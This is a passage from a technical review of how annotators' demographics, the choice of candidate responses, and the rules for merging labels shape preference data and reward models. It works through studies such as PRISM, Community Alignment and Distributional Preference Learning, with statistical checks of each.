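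For comparison, the researchers looked at 44 cases in which one person scored an identical response more than once. The average gap was 5.8 points and the median was 1. These can't be the 44 cases that Ghafouri and colleagues examined, which all had gaps of at least 15 points. Taken at face value, the two averages mean that differences between people are about six times as large as the noise in one person's scores.

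The real ratio is probably smaller. Nearly all of the repeated responses came from two similar models answering one prompt, so the participant saw both copies on the same screen and could easily give them the same score. Ghafouri and colleagues found much larger swings in PRISM when they did not limit the search to such cases. The average gap between people is also measured from the highest score to the lowest, so it tends to grow with the number of raters, and 14 of the 40 responses had three or more. The comparison still makes it unlikely that imprecise use of the slider explains most of the 35 points.

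The remaining variation could belong to the person part or to the person-by-item part. Kirk and colleagues point out that someone who gives every response a low score may be a harsh grader, or may belong to a community that all of the models serve badly. Researchers can't tell which from the data. Rescaling each person's scores to a common average removes the effect of harsh grading, but also any sign of real dissatisfaction.

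Differences in scores between demographic groups look small, and Kirk and colleagues describe them as very minor. Groups could still favour different responses while giving the same average score. The ranking of the models shifts somewhat from group to group, but these rankings reflect differences in what people asked about as well as differences in taste.

Like demographic traits, participants' stated values and the visible features of responses are weak predictors in PRISM. Participants said in the survey how much they valued qualities such as factuality, creativity and safety, but their answers correlated only weakly with the reasons they later gave for choosing a response. A refusal lowered a score by nine points on average and a list raised it by seven, but seven such features together accounted for less than 6% of the variance in scores. The low figures for age or religion therefore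 partly reflect how hard it is to predict single scores from anything.

DICES, a 2023 dataset of safety ratings, is better suited to separating these parts. Kirk and colleagues contrast it with PRISM because DICES was designed to have several people with recorded demographics judge the same conversation, while such overlaps in PRISM are accidental.

### A survey of American and German annotators

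Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, controlled what people judged. They took prompts about gender from existing test sets and had a model without safety training answer them, sometimes with an extra instruction, such as to respond as an empathetic person or as someone who believes in patriarchy. They selected 1,761 responses and translated them into German. They recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through Prolific, and each judged five randomly drawn responses. Participants used a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" to rate five qualities: toxicity, stereotypical bias, helpfulness, emotional awareness (whether the model recognises and considers the user's feelings) and sensitivity (whether the response is thoughtful, encouraging and open). This gave 27,375 ratings.

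The researchers merged the five points into three (disagree, neutral, agree) and fitted a cumulative link mixed model, a form of regression for ordered answers. For each boundary k between two answers,

log [ P(answer above k) / P(answer at or below k) ] = country + gender + age + politics + ethnicity + person + context − threshold_k

The person term allows for some individuals agreeing more readily than others. The paper uses "context" to mean the instructions given to the model, so the context term apparently represents those instructions rather than individual responses. The statistical model estimates one shift for each combination of group and quality, and applies it to every response. It therefore measures the group part of the decomposition but has no group-by-item part.

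Seven of the 70 demographic coefficients were significant at the 5% level. The table's last column converts each one into percentages, assuming a statement that half of the comparison group would agree with.

| Group and comparison group | Quality | Odds ratio | If 50% of the comparison group agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men, compared with women | Toxicity | 0.82 | 45% |
| Men, compared with women | Stereotypical bias | 0.79 | 44% |
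| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Sensitivity | 1.28 | 56% |
| Conservatives, compared with liberals | Emotional awareness | 1.27 | 56% |
| Black participants, compared with white | Sensitivity | 1.58 | 61% |
| Black participants, compared with white | Emotional awareness | 1.44 | 59% |
| Ages 51–60, compared with 18–30 | Helpfulness | 0.59 | 37% |

In the text, Ali and colleagues describe these results as percentages. For example, men rated responses "18% less toxic", and Black participants rated them 58% more sensitive. The odds ratios in the appendix show that these are changes in odds, the probability of an event divided by the probability that it doesn't happen. If half of the women agree that a response is toxic, their odds are 1 and the men's odds are 0.82, so 0.82/1.82, or 45%, of the men agree, a gap of five percentage points. Likewise, odds that are 58% higher raise agreement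 from 50% to 61%, not to 79%.

The abstract also mistakenly gives 27.9% as the difference between conservatives and liberals on emotional awareness. In the body and the appendix, 27.9% is the difference on sensitivity, and the difference on emotional awareness is 27%. The two figures are close, but anyone who quotes the abstract will attach the number to the wrong quality.

Seven of the 70 results are significant, where chance alone would produce three or four. Five of the seven have p-values of 0.002 or less, and chance would rarely produce even one that low. A general habit of agreeing with statements doesn't explain the pattern either, because Black participants and conservatives gave higher ratings for sensitivity and emotional awareness but not significantly higher ones for toxicity, bias or helpfulness. The age effect is more doubtful. Only the 94 people aged 51 to 60 found the responses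 significantly less helpful than the youngest group did, and the age groups just below and above them differed little from the youngest. If age itself mattered, we would expect a more gradual change.

Nationality made no significant difference to any of the five qualities. But both countries are rich and Western, and the material was about a single subject.

### How much of the variation the groups explain

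The regression also gives a rough answer to how large these effects are beside the spread of individual ratings. In a model of this type, each answer comes from an underlying continuous judgement, and its random part has a variance of π²/3, or about 3.29. The coefficient for men on toxicity is −0.197. Two groups of equal size whose averages are 0.197 apart add

0.197² / 4 ≈ 0.0097

to the variance. Gender therefore accounts for about 0.0097/3.29, or 0.3%, of the variation in toxicity judgements. This is an upper estimate, because the differences between persons and contexts make the total variance larger still. The same calculation, with each group weighted by its share of the sample, puts every one of the seven effects below 1%.

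According to the model, if a randomly chosen man and woman read the same response, the woman finds it more toxic about 53% of the time. The corresponding figure for sensitivity between Black and white participants is about 58%, so a guess based on ethnicity would be only slightly better than a coin toss.

The small gender effect is more notable because every prompt was about gender, and some of the responses came from a model told to believe in patriarchy. If men and women consistently judged AI responses differently, we would expect a large gap here.

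Ali and colleagues also measured how much people agreed with members of their own group about toxicity. They used Krippendorff's alpha, which, like kappa, corrects for chance agreement.

| Group | Alpha for toxicity |
|---|---|
| Black | 0.44 |
| Liberal | 0.39 |
| Women | 0.38 |
| Men | 0.38 |
| White | 0.35 |
| Conservative | 0.33 |

If each group had its own shared view of toxicity, these alphas would be much higher. Because each person judged each response only once, the low alphas could reflect taste, different readings of "toxic" or careless answers. They also don't show whether people agree more with their own group than with outsiders. Testing that would require the alpha between groups, for example between liberals and conservatives who rated the same responses.

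These calculations apply to single ratings, which are very noisy. If inattention and passing moods caused 60% of the variance, a trait could explain at most the other 40%, and gender's 0.3% of the total would be 0.75% of that predictable part. Gender would still be a weak predictor, but the adjusted figure would no longer understate its role in people's lasting opinions.

The regression also does not show how much groups differ on particular responses. Men might be much more tolerant than women of one type of joke and less tolerant of another, and these differences would almost cancel out in the average. Only differences of this kind affect which of two responses a group prefers, so the average group differences in the survey are poor evidence about what a reward model would learn from each group. Ali and colleagues then trained models on each group's ratings, which tests this more directly.

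### Judgements of fairness

An earlier study of fairness in content moderation comes closer to measuring group-by-item differences. *Whose Preferences?* (Lerner, Dorner and colleagues, 2024) asked annotators from Prolific and Mechanical Turk to read two comments that mentioned different social groups and judge how a moderator should treat one compared with the other. An annotator's general strictness should mostly cancel out of this comparison because it affects how they judge both comments.

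*Whose Preferences?* found significant gaps by age, political stance, education and LGBTQ+ identity. It is less clear whether it found one by race, because the abstract includes race but the conclusions do not. The social groups mentioned in the comments also strongly affected what people considered fair. We would expect background to matter most on this kind of subject, because the annotators may belong to one of the groups that the comments are about.

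The gaps also appeared when annotators estimated what the average American would think. People with different values could still agree on what the public believes, so at least some of the difference may come from how they see public opinion, or from a tendency to assume that others share their views. Asking annotators to answer for the general public rather than themselves may therefore not remove the effect of their backgrounds and values.

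Lerner and colleagues then trained a separate classifier on each demographic group's annotations. The classifiers' accuracy differed significantly on a common test set. An equal vote among these classifiers was more accurate for several intersections of groups than a single classifier trained on everyone's annotations. This suggests that the group labels carried usable information on this task, although a classifier can also be less accurate because its group's answers are less consistent.

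### Disagreement within a culture

Members of a culture share rules about manners, family and religion, so culture might seem to predict preferences better than age or gender does. In *Whose Norms?*, Borah, Augenstein and Mihalcea (2026) tested situations in which such a rule conflicts with what an individual wants. For instance, a guest at a dinner in India can wait for the host to begin, as custom requires, or start eating while the food is hot.

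In a study with participants from five countries, whether people chose to follow a custom depended mainly on the country where the scene was set. People seem to adjust their judgement to the setting rather than apply their own country's rules everywhere. Participants agreed with each other least about scenes set in their own culture, possibly because insiders know when people may ignore a custom and outsiders don't.

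If the same holds for judgements of AI responses, a developer who hires annotators from a country to learn its preferences should expect them to disagree, perhaps more than foreigners would about the same question. Their average answer might still differ from the average elsewhere. Community Alignment, a much larger survey that also covered five countries, is better evidence here because its participants chose between AI responses.

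### The same gap, described in two ways

In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) report almost no group differences. They collected about 23,000 judgements from 550 annotators on 2,262 dilemmas that a user might bring to an AI model. In one, a flash sale for a trip to Iceland ends in five minutes, and the user hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. Ten annotators read each dilemma and picked the better of two actions. One action expressed a trait (empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness or impulsiveness), and the other went against it.

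Taubenfeld and colleagues report that support for the traits was consistent across nationality, age and gender. Men and women both favoured the assertive action 49% of the time, and American and English annotators both favoured the empathetic action 42% of the time. The largest differences between sizeable groups were a few percentage points. Support for emotion regulation was 50% among English annotators and 46% among Americans, and support for empathy was 47% among annotators under 35 and 41% among those aged 45 to 54.

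This six-point gap is slightly larger than the difference between men and women on toxicity in the survey by Ali and colleagues, which is five points when half of the women agree. The findings hardly conflict, but one team describes its gap as part of a systematic demographic effect, while the other describes a gap of about the same size as consistency. The difference between the age groups would be statistically significant, at about three standard errors, if every judgement were independent. But each annotator contributed around 40 judgements, so the uncertainty is larger and the gap may be due to a few individuals.

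The consistent averages are also weaker evidence of shared preferences than they appear. The researchers tried to write some dilemmas in which the better choice expressed the trait, some in which it did not, and some with no clear answer. Anyone who judged each situation on its merits would support the trait about half the time. Two groups could disagree about many dilemmas and still have the same average, if each group was more assertive in about half of them. Most annotators were from the United States or the United Kingdom, so the results provide little evidence about wider cultural differences.

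### Significance, effect size and prediction

A significance test asks whether chance could plausibly explain a gap, and the answer depends on the size of the sample as much as on the size of the gap. For two groups of n people with rates near 50%, the standard error of the difference is about √(0.5/n). Consider a real gap of five percentage points:

| People in each group | Standard error | Gap in standard errors |
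|---|---|---|
| 100 | 7.1 points | 0.7 |
| 1,000 | 2.2 points | 2.2 |
| 10,000 | 0.7 points | 7.1 |

If 50% of one group and 45% of another prefer response A, researchers who sample 100 people per group would report no significant difference by the usual threshold of about two standard errors. With 10,000 per group, they could be nearly certain of a difference. The larger sample doesn't change how similar the groups are or how little a person's group helps predict their preference. Someone who guesses by group can expect to be right at most 52.5% of the time.

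Treating someone as typical of their group because the group's average differs is a form of the ecological fallacy, the mistake of drawing conclusions about individuals from group-level data. In 1950, the sociologist William Robinson showed that US states with more immigrants had higher literacy rates, even though immigrants were less likely to be literate than people born in the country. Immigrants had tended to settle in states where literacy was high. In preference data, the mistake would be to assume that a conservative annotator wants "conservative" responses, or that one annotator from Kenya can stand in for another.

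The composition of an annotation team can matter even when background only weakly predicts individual preferences. When people are almost evenly divided, a small gap between groups can decide which response wins. If 52% of women and 47% of men prefer response A, a large team of women will produce a majority for A and a large team of men a majority for B. Training can then make the policy produce the majority's choice almost every time, as the example with a small β showed. If 80% of women and 75% of men preferred A, the same five-point gap would not change which response wins.

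The groups may also differ far more on a few subjects than they do on average. The fairness judgements suggest this, and averages over hundreds of unrelated prompts would not show it. To find such cases, researchers would need many annotators from each group to judge the same preference pairs, with some pairs repeated.

A reward model meant to reflect individual differences can learn at most the group-by-item part of a preference from demographic labels. The low agreement within groups suggests that the person-by-item part is larger, and the model can learn that part only from information about the individual, such as a record of their earlier choices. A dataset that stores each annotator's age and nationality but not which labels came from the same person would lose this information.

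## How recruitment, candidate responses and label merging change the data

Before training a reward model, a developer decides whom to ask, which responses to show them, and what to do when their answers differ. Any of these decisions can remove a preference from the data, and the reward model then can't learn it.

### Letting a small group choose for everyone

Ideally, a researcher studying how the choice of annotators affects people who were not asked would train a language model on feedback from, say, 100 American men and measure how well it serves American women. Kirk and colleagues used a simpler substitute. PRISM's participants had already rated replies from 21 existing models, so the researchers used the ratings from small groups of participants to pick one of these models for everyone.

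The main analysis used PRISM's census-matched American sample of about 230 people. The researchers repeatedly drew groups of 10, 20, 50 or 100 people from the whole sample, as well as groups of 100 made up only of men, only of white people, or only of people aged 45 and over. For each group, they picked the model its members rated highest on average. They then calculated how well that model suited the whole sample and three parts of it: people who are not men, people who are not white, and people under 45.

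They measured this "welfare" in two ways. The mean rating is the average score, from 1 to 100, that people gave the model's replies to their opening messages. The mean choice is how often a person rated the model highest, as a share of the conversations in which it appeared. Someone who saw a model in four conversations and rated it highest in one contributes 0.25. The mean rating reflects how strongly people feel but, unlike the mean choice, it assumes that everyone uses the slider in the same way.

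Smaller groups were more likely to pick a model that people liked less. Participants had seen 14 of the 21 models on average, and in random draws of ten people from PRISM, each model had only about six raters. With so few raters, one or two enthusiasts can decide which model wins.

The annotation teams for InstructGPT and Anthropic's early assistant had around 40 and 30 core members respectively, within the size range of these groups. But each annotator made far more comparisons than a PRISM participant did. Averaging over that many labels would remove much of the noise in single ratings, but not the influence of the team's particular tastes.

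When a group was drawn from only one part of the population, the models it picked were usually worse for people outside that part. Groups of men picked models that suited the whole sample less well than those picked by mixed groups of the same size. Groups of white people picked models that seemed to suit the whole sample slightly better than those picked by representative groups, but people who are not white were worse off. A developer who looked only at the average would have counted this as an improvement.

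The experiment probably overstates the loss to outsiders. Members of a representative group also belong to the population whose welfare the researchers measure, so an unusually high rating from a woman can both help a model win and count as evidence that it suits women. When the group is all men, women's ratings don't affect which model wins. Kirk and colleagues add that the groups' choices, like other comparisons in PRISM, may reflect the topics people discussed as well as their tastes. The results were similar for the British sample and when the researchers filled in missing ratings with estimates, but neither check separates the effects of taste and topic.

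In the American sample, people compared up to four replies to their opening message, and no model was chosen more than 45% of the time on average. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a single model is unlikely to satisfy everyone, especially since the chance that someone would prefer it to all 20 others can only be lower.

However, a model that wins 45% of four-way contests can still have a clear lead. If the other three models are equally good and share the remaining 55%, each gets about 18%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the leading model would then beat any one of them 45/(45 + 18.3) = 71% of the time. The quality of a model's replies also varies from prompt to prompt, so people with identical tastes would still not always choose the same model. The 45% ceiling therefore reflects differences between prompts and replies as well as differences between people.

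### Candidate responses that leave out common values

A representative group of annotators is of little use if the candidate responses don't include any they would want. Suppose a user is struggling with a loss. Some people would like comfort that draws on their faith, and others would prefer secular advice. If every response is secular, a religious annotator has to choose on some other basis, such as tone or length, and the label doesn't record their preference for faith-based comfort.

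*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli et al., 2026) examines how often this happens. The team, mostly at Meta, compared the preferences of 15,000 people with the output of 21 language models. The polling company YouGov recruited nationally representative samples in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India.

The comparison used two dimensions that Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One runs from traditional values, which emphasise religion and custom, to secular-rational values, which emphasise reason and social change. The other runs from survival values (economic and physical security) to self-expression values (individual autonomy). The researchers chose these dimensions as a minimum that a preference dataset should be able to capture, and don't claim that they cover everything people disagree about.

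Each participant saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as requests for travel tips or help with writing, and chose one of four responses to each. The researchers had prepared one balanced response and two that leaned towards opposite ends of a value dimension. The fourth was the default response of Meta's Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. On the prompts that tested the two dimensions (70% of the total), a choice scored 0 for the traditional or survival response, 0.5 for the balanced one, and 1 for the secular-rational or self-expression one. A person's position on each dimension was their average score on its prompts.

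In all five countries, people's positions clustered around the midpoint but spread widely in every direction. A substantial share of the population held each combination of values, such as traditional and self-expressive. Nationality would therefore predict individual preferences poorly here too.

The 21 models then answered the same prompts freely, and a judge based on OpenAI's GPT-4o compared each answer with the balanced response. In English, all the models leaned towards secular-rational and self-expression values. The lean was weaker in French, Italian and Portuguese, and in Hindi some models moved towards traditional and survival values.

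Zhang, Milli and colleagues report that the English responses align with only 41% of human preferences. That figure is the share of people who scored, on each of the two dimensions, at or above the lowest score of any model. It doesn't measure how often people got the answer they wanted. The other 59% were more traditional than every model, more survival-oriented than every model, or both.

Some of the spread among people must be noise. If the two dimensions had equal numbers of prompts, each participant answered about seven on each. Someone who picked at random among the three prepared responses would have an average with a standard deviation of

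√(1/6) / √7 ≈ 0.15

around the midpoint, on a scale from 0 to 1. A model's score averages over all of the prompts, so it varies less. The main analysis also leaves out every choice of the Llama response, which was the option closest to what chatbots normally produce, so people who were content with it count for less. But noise would scatter the models' scores in both directions, and all 21 moved in the same one. The shared lean is therefore better evidence than the exact figure of 41%.

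### Asking for four different responses

Developers usually fill a candidate set by sampling responses independently, from one model or several. In one study, only 15% of sets of four responses sampled this way included at least one that expressed traditional values, averaged across models, and 30% included at least one that expressed survival values. Making the models' word choice more random did not reliably raise these percentages.

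If each response has the same chance p of expressing a value, the chance that at least one in four does so is

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)⁴

Coverage of 15% implies that p is about 4%, and 30% implies about 8.5%. To raise coverage of traditional values to 60%, a developer would need about 23 independent responses per prompt, far more than an annotator can compare. The real number would be higher because p is close to zero on some prompts, where extra responses hardly help.

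Zhang, Milli and colleagues propose having one model write all four responses together, with the instruction to "represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. It raised coverage of traditional values from 15% to 60% and of survival values from 30% to 53%, although the instruction mentioned neither. Around half of the candidate sets still had no response with survival values.

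The researchers also tested whether a model could learn a value from each kind of candidate set. They used PRISM's opening prompts with three sets of candidates: independent samples from one Llama model, PRISM's original replies from 21 models, and deliberately varied responses from one Llama model. In place of human annotators, GPT-4o always picked the response closer to a chosen value. The researchers then trained Llama models on these choices with several methods, including DPO and group relative policy optimization (GRPO). GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that favours responses scoring above the average of several responses to the same prompt.

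Models trained on varied candidate responses beat the original model at expressing the chosen value roughly 70% to 90% of the time, while those trained on independently sampled responses did so only about as often as chance would predict. Asking one model for varied responses also worked much better than sampling independently from 21 models.

These results are stronger evidence of the problem than of the solution. The simulated annotator judged responses by a single value, so if training fails even with its labels, it is unlikely to succeed with those of real people, who also respond to length, errors and style. For the same reason, real people's choices among varied responses would probably teach a model less than the simulated annotator's did. The simulated annotator also graded the results, so the high win rates partly show that the models learned its interpretation of, for example, traditional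 values.

The researchers used the method to build Community Alignment, a public dataset of 233,319 comparisons. A separate group of 3,603 paid annotators from the same five countries chose among four responses at each turn of a conversation. In the first turn, three of these were deliberately varied and the fourth was a default Llama response. Two thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained their choice in 44% of them. The median annotator made 67 comparisons across 26 conversations, compared with 19 comparisons across six conversations in PRISM, so there is more data for learning an individual's tastes.

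At least ten people judged the responses to each of 2,582 prompts. That is enough votes to begin to see how disagreement varies across prompts, which an average agreement rate like InstructGPT's doesn't show. However, a reward model is trained on the separate votes only if the developer doesn't merge them first.

### What merging does to a vote

Suppose that 60% of people prefer response A to response B, and a developer asks three of them. If the developer keeps all three labels, A wins 60% of them on average, and the Bradley-Terry gap between the two scores is log(0.60/0.40), or about 0.4. If the developer records only the majority label, A wins more often, because a majority of three people favours A 65% of the time. The more annotators there are, the more the majority label exaggerates their preference:

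| Annotators per pair | Majority label favours A | Implied gap in reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 0.4 |
| 3 | 65% | 0.6 |
| 5 | 68% | 0.8 |
| 101 | 98% | 3.9 |

With more annotators, researchers can measure more accurately how preferences are split, but a majority vote discards that information and makes the preference look almost universal. Keeping each annotator's label, or the share who chose each response (a soft label), avoids this exaggeration.

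Under full consensus, the developer keeps only pairs on which all annotators agree. With three annotators and the same 60–40 split, 28% of pairs survive, and A wins 77% of those. A milder option is to drop only the items with the sharpest disagreement, as the public HelpSteer2 release did, so its annotators appear to have disagreed less than they did. Dropping contested items makes sense if disagreement comes mainly from carelessness, but it also removes the pairs on which people have firm and opposite tastes.

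### Does keeping disagreement reduce toxicity?

Ali and colleagues tested several merging rules on the ratings from their survey of American and German participants. The 1,761 responses had an average of 3.1 raters each. For about 85% of responses, the raters did not all give the same answer on the five-point scale. That figure includes small differences, such as between "disagree" and "strongly disagree". Three people choosing among the five options at random would give at least two different answers 96% of the time.

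DPO trains on preference pairs, so the researchers paired individually rated responses, treating the better-rated one as chosen and the worse-rated one as rejected. They trained seven open models, with 1 to 14 billion parameters, on pairs from the toxicity ratings. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini then scored the toxicity of the trained models' responses from 0 to 1. The results are relevant to reward models only because DPO uses the same formula.

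The table uses a response that two people rated 1 ("strongly disagree" that it is toxic) and one rated 5. The label counts follow from the definitions of the rules and the 85% disagreement rate, and the number of training pairs may differ.

| Merging rule | Label for ratings of 1, 1 and 5 | Labels left | Change in toxicity score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 1, 1 and 5 | 5,475 | −0.242 |
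| Average, rounded | 2 | 1,761 | −0.229 |
| Majority vote | 1 | 1,761 | −0.158 |
| One rating at random | 1 or 5 | 1,761 | −0.146 |
| Full consensus | none | about 260 | −0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than taking a majority vote did (0.242/0.158 = 1.53). Ali and colleagues conclude that disagreement carries useful information and that majority votes weaken training by suppressing minority perspectives.

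The other rows suggest a simpler explanation. The rules that did best use all of the ratings, whether or not they preserve disagreement. Picking one rating at random keeps minority views in the data, because an opinion held by a third of raters still makes up about a third of the labels. It mainly reduces the number of ratings, yet it lost 0.096 of the toxicity reduction, more than the 0.084 lost with majority voting. Averaging erases the minority view, since a response rated 1, 1 and 5 becomes a 2, but it worked almost as well as keeping every rating.

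The poor result for majority voting may also be specific to the five-point scale. Ali and colleagues broke ties at random, and ties are common with three raters and five options. If all options were equally likely, three raters would give three different answers 48% of the time. A majority vote is then the same as picking one of the ratings at random, which fits the finding that the two rules gave similar results. When three raters choose between two responses, there is always a majority.

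Differences in the amount of training data could therefore explain much of the 53%, and probably most of the failure of full consensus. A fairer test would use the same number of pairs for each rule. Even then, a larger drop in toxicity would not show that a model represents more viewpoints, because it might only have learned more accurately what most raters agreed on.

### Coarser scales and single-group data

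In a second experiment, the researchers merged answer options instead of raters. Toxicity fell by 0.242 with all five points, by 0.225 when they reduced the scale to disagree, neutral and agree, and by 0.198 when they also dropped the neutral answers. The reduction was 22% larger with five points than with two. The amount of data may matter here too, because removing neutral answers shrinks the dataset, and a coarser scale turns small differences between two responses into ties. Participants had answered on five points, so the experiment doesn't show how they would have rated responses on a simpler scale.

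In another experiment, Ali and colleagues trained separate models on ratings from different groups. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 0.049 higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives' ratings, and models trained on white participants' ratings scored 0.046 higher than those trained on Black participants' ratings. Models trained on women's ratings scored 0.035 lower on toxicity than those trained on men's. The paper's introduction reports slightly different gaps of 5.0, 4.7 and 3.4 percentage points. Training on emotional awareness ratings had no significant effect on toxicity, and training on toxicity ratings had no significant effect on emotional awareness.

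Differences in the amount of data can't explain these gaps, because each comparison used equal numbers of ratings from the two groups. But the datasets were small. The 138 Black participants gave at most 690 ratings of emotional awareness, spread over a pool of 1,761 responses, so the two groups in that comparison must have rated largely different responses.

The statistical tests don't account for this kind of luck. Ali and colleagues combined the results of the seven models, which shows that a gap holds across models, but all seven learned from the same two sets of ratings. If one group happened to receive more informative responses, every model would show the same gap. The researchers could check for this by randomly splitting a single group in half, training on each half, and measuring how much the results differ.

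It is also unclear what the models learned from each group. Conservatives and Black participants gave higher ratings for emotional awareness in the survey, yet training on their ratings produced models with lower scores. If the researchers accepted responses based on how high their ratings were, more mediocre responses would be accepted from a more generous group, and the model would learn a lower standard. The gap would then depend on how the researchers built the pairs. If they compared only ratings from the same person, generosity would cancel out, and the gap would have to come from how the groups ranked the responses.

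The AI scorer, GPT-4o-mini, matters most in this experiment. Two human experts checked 50 responses, and their average agreement with the scorer was 85%. If GPT-4o-mini is too strict or too lenient, both models' scores shift and the gap between them hardly changes, but a bias towards one group's idea of emotional awareness would change the gap. For example, GPT-4o-mini may have scored the model trained on liberals' feedback higher, while conservatives might have preferred the other model. Asking members of both groups to rate the trained models would show whether this happened.

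The choice of prompts is a less likely explanation. Every version of the data drew on the same gender-related prompts, so the topic can't account for a difference between two merging rules or rating scales. The prompts do limit how far the results apply. The seven models that the researchers trained lacked the usual safety restrictions, as did the model that wrote the survey's responses. There was plenty of toxicity to remove, but there would not be with ordinary requests for recipes or code.

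The last experiment trained on both toxicity and emotional awareness. DPO lowered toxicity by 0.159 and raised emotional awareness by 0.084, compared with 0.020 and 0.029 for GRPO. The experiment tested only one setup of each method, so it doesn't show that DPO is better in general.

Training a DPO model on toxicity preferences alone lowered its toxicity by 0.243, significantly more than training one on both toxicity and emotional awareness. Participants had also rated 21% of the emotionally aware responses as toxic, so a response could be preferred for its emotional awareness but rejected for its toxicity. Merging the two sets of pairs therefore gives the model conflicting training signals even if every annotator agrees.

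### Several acceptable answers, one winner

All of these merging rules depend on which answers annotators were allowed to give. If annotators must choose the better response, the data will contain a winner even when an annotator would have accepted either. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) looked at what this format leaves out, using examples such as the question of when Malaysia became independent. A person may answer 1957, when the Federation of Malaya gained independence, or 1963, when Malaya joined with Sabah, Sarawak and Singapore to form Malaysia. A developer who keeps only the more popular answer would teach a model that the other is worse.

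Twenty Malaysian participants judged responses to 107 prompts about subjects such as language, religion and work. Three participants read each prompt with three AI responses and marked each response as acceptable or not, with a short reason. They could accept all of the responses or none. On 85 prompts (79%), at least two responses were each acceptable to two or more of the three participants. On 44 prompts (41%), at least two responses tied for the most support.

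The researchers call the additional majority-supported responses "hidden consensus" and suggest that they reflect different cultural, historical or regional perspectives. The 79% is weak evidence for this, because participants accepted 625 of the 963 responses they judged, or 65%. Suppose that every acceptance were an independent event with this probability, whatever the prompt and whoever the judge. The chance that at least two of three people accept a response would be

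0.65² × (3 − 2 × 0.65) ≈ 0.72

and by the same formula, the chance that at least two of the three responses reach this threshold would be

0.72² × (3 − 2 × 0.72) ≈ 0.81

The observed 79% is almost exactly what general leniency would produce. To address the worry that some participants accepted anything, Chua and colleagues compared how many responses each person accepted with how often that person agreed with the majority, and found no link. But a correlation across 20 people can't rule out much, and it doesn't replace a comparison with the agreement expected by chance.

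The participants' written reasons are more informative. On a prompt about showing solidarity with Gaza at work, all three participants accepted a response with pragmatic advice. Two also accepted one that weighed moral principle against career obligations, citing this balance and its realistic options. A label that recorded only the winner would omit the second response, although most participants had a clear reason to accept it.

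Chua and colleagues also argue that picking one winner distorts which responses seem popular. The first response in each set won on 57 prompts, the second on 36 and the third on 14, although a majority accepted them on 79, 80 and 73 prompts respectively. Much of this distortion may come from how the researchers broke ties. The second response had more total acceptances than the first (220 against 212), so it may have won far less often because ties went to the earlier response.

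The study did not train a reward model. Ordinary reward models score every response rather than keeping only one winner per prompt, so two responses with similar support can receive similar scores. But the scores don't show whether the lower-scoring response was good enough, because a person who finds both responses excellent and slightly prefers A gives the same label as someone who considers B unacceptable. Recruiting a larger or more diverse group doesn't solve this if the form doesn't let people record the difference. Formats that allow ties and slight preferences, such as MultiPref's, keep part of this information unless the developer discards the ties before training, as OpenAI did for InstructGPT.

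## What one reward model learns from people who disagree

A reward model has to turn annotators' votes into one score per response, even if the annotators want different things. This remains true when the developer recruits a representative group of annotators, shows them varied responses and keeps every vote.

### The score gap for a split pair

Take one preference pair and let p be the share of annotators who choose A. Write g for the gap r_A − r_B between the two scores, and σ(g) = 1/(1 + exp(−g)) for the Bradley-Terry probability that A wins. The average loss on the pair is

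loss(g) = −p · log σ(g) − (1 − p) · log(1 − σ(g))

The slope of this loss is σ(g) − p, so the loss is lowest where σ(g) = p. Solving for the gap gives

g = log(p / (1 − p))

For a 70–30 split, the gap is g = log(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Only p appears in the formula, so the gap is the same whether 30% of annotators firmly prefer B or every annotator is unsure and picks B three times in ten. Collecting more votes would not show which is the case.

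A policy that always gives A does little harm if everyone is unsure, but if 30% of users firmly prefer B, they get the response they like less every time. To tell these two cases apart, a developer needs repeated choices from the same person and a record of who made them.

In most real crowds, each person has their own gap between A and B. The share p is the average of everyone's choice probabilities, and the fit converts that average back into a single gap. Because σ is curved, the result usually differs from the average of the individual gaps. For example, if half of the people have a gap of 3 and the other half a gap of −1, the average gap is 1. Their choice probabilities are 95% and 27%, which average to 61%, so the fitted gap is only 0.45.

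### How strength of preference disappears

In that example the fitted gap at least has the right sign. It can also point the wrong way. Suppose that 60% of people value A 3 units more than B, while 40% value B 10 units more than A. The larger group chooses A 95.3% of the time and the smaller group almost never does, so A's share of the vote is

0.6 × 0.953 + 0.4 × 0.00005 = 57.2%

The fitted gap is log(0.572/0.428) = 0.29 in favour of A. But the average difference in value is 0.6 × 3 − 0.4 × 10 = −2.2, so B is worth more to the group as a whole.

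This happens because once a preference is strong, making it stronger no longer changes people's choices. In the table, the 60% keep the same preferences, and only how strongly the other 40% prefer B changes.

| How much the 40% prefer B | Votes for A | Fitted gap | Average difference in value (A − B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 unit | 67.9% | 0.75 | 1.4 |
| 3 units | 59.1% | 0.37 | 0.6 |
| 10 units | 57.2% | 0.29 | −2.2 |
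| 100 units | 57.2% | 0.29 | −38.2 |

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, describe a hypothetical company that trains a college admissions chatbot on feedback from its customers, most of whom come from high-income families. The high-income customers mildly prefer not to read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, but a few low-income students need the information to work out how to pay for college. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less because most of the feedback favours that, although the minority loses far more than the majority gains.

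A better fitting method can't fix this in general. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons don't always determine which response has the higher average value. Suppose everyone picks the response they value more. If 60% prefer A by 3 units and 40% prefer B by 10, A gets 60% of the votes, but B's average is higher by 2.2 units. If 60% prefer A by 10 and 40% prefer B by 3, A still gets 60% of the votes, and its average is higher by 4.8 units. The labels are identical in both cases, so any method that learns from them alone must give the same answer.

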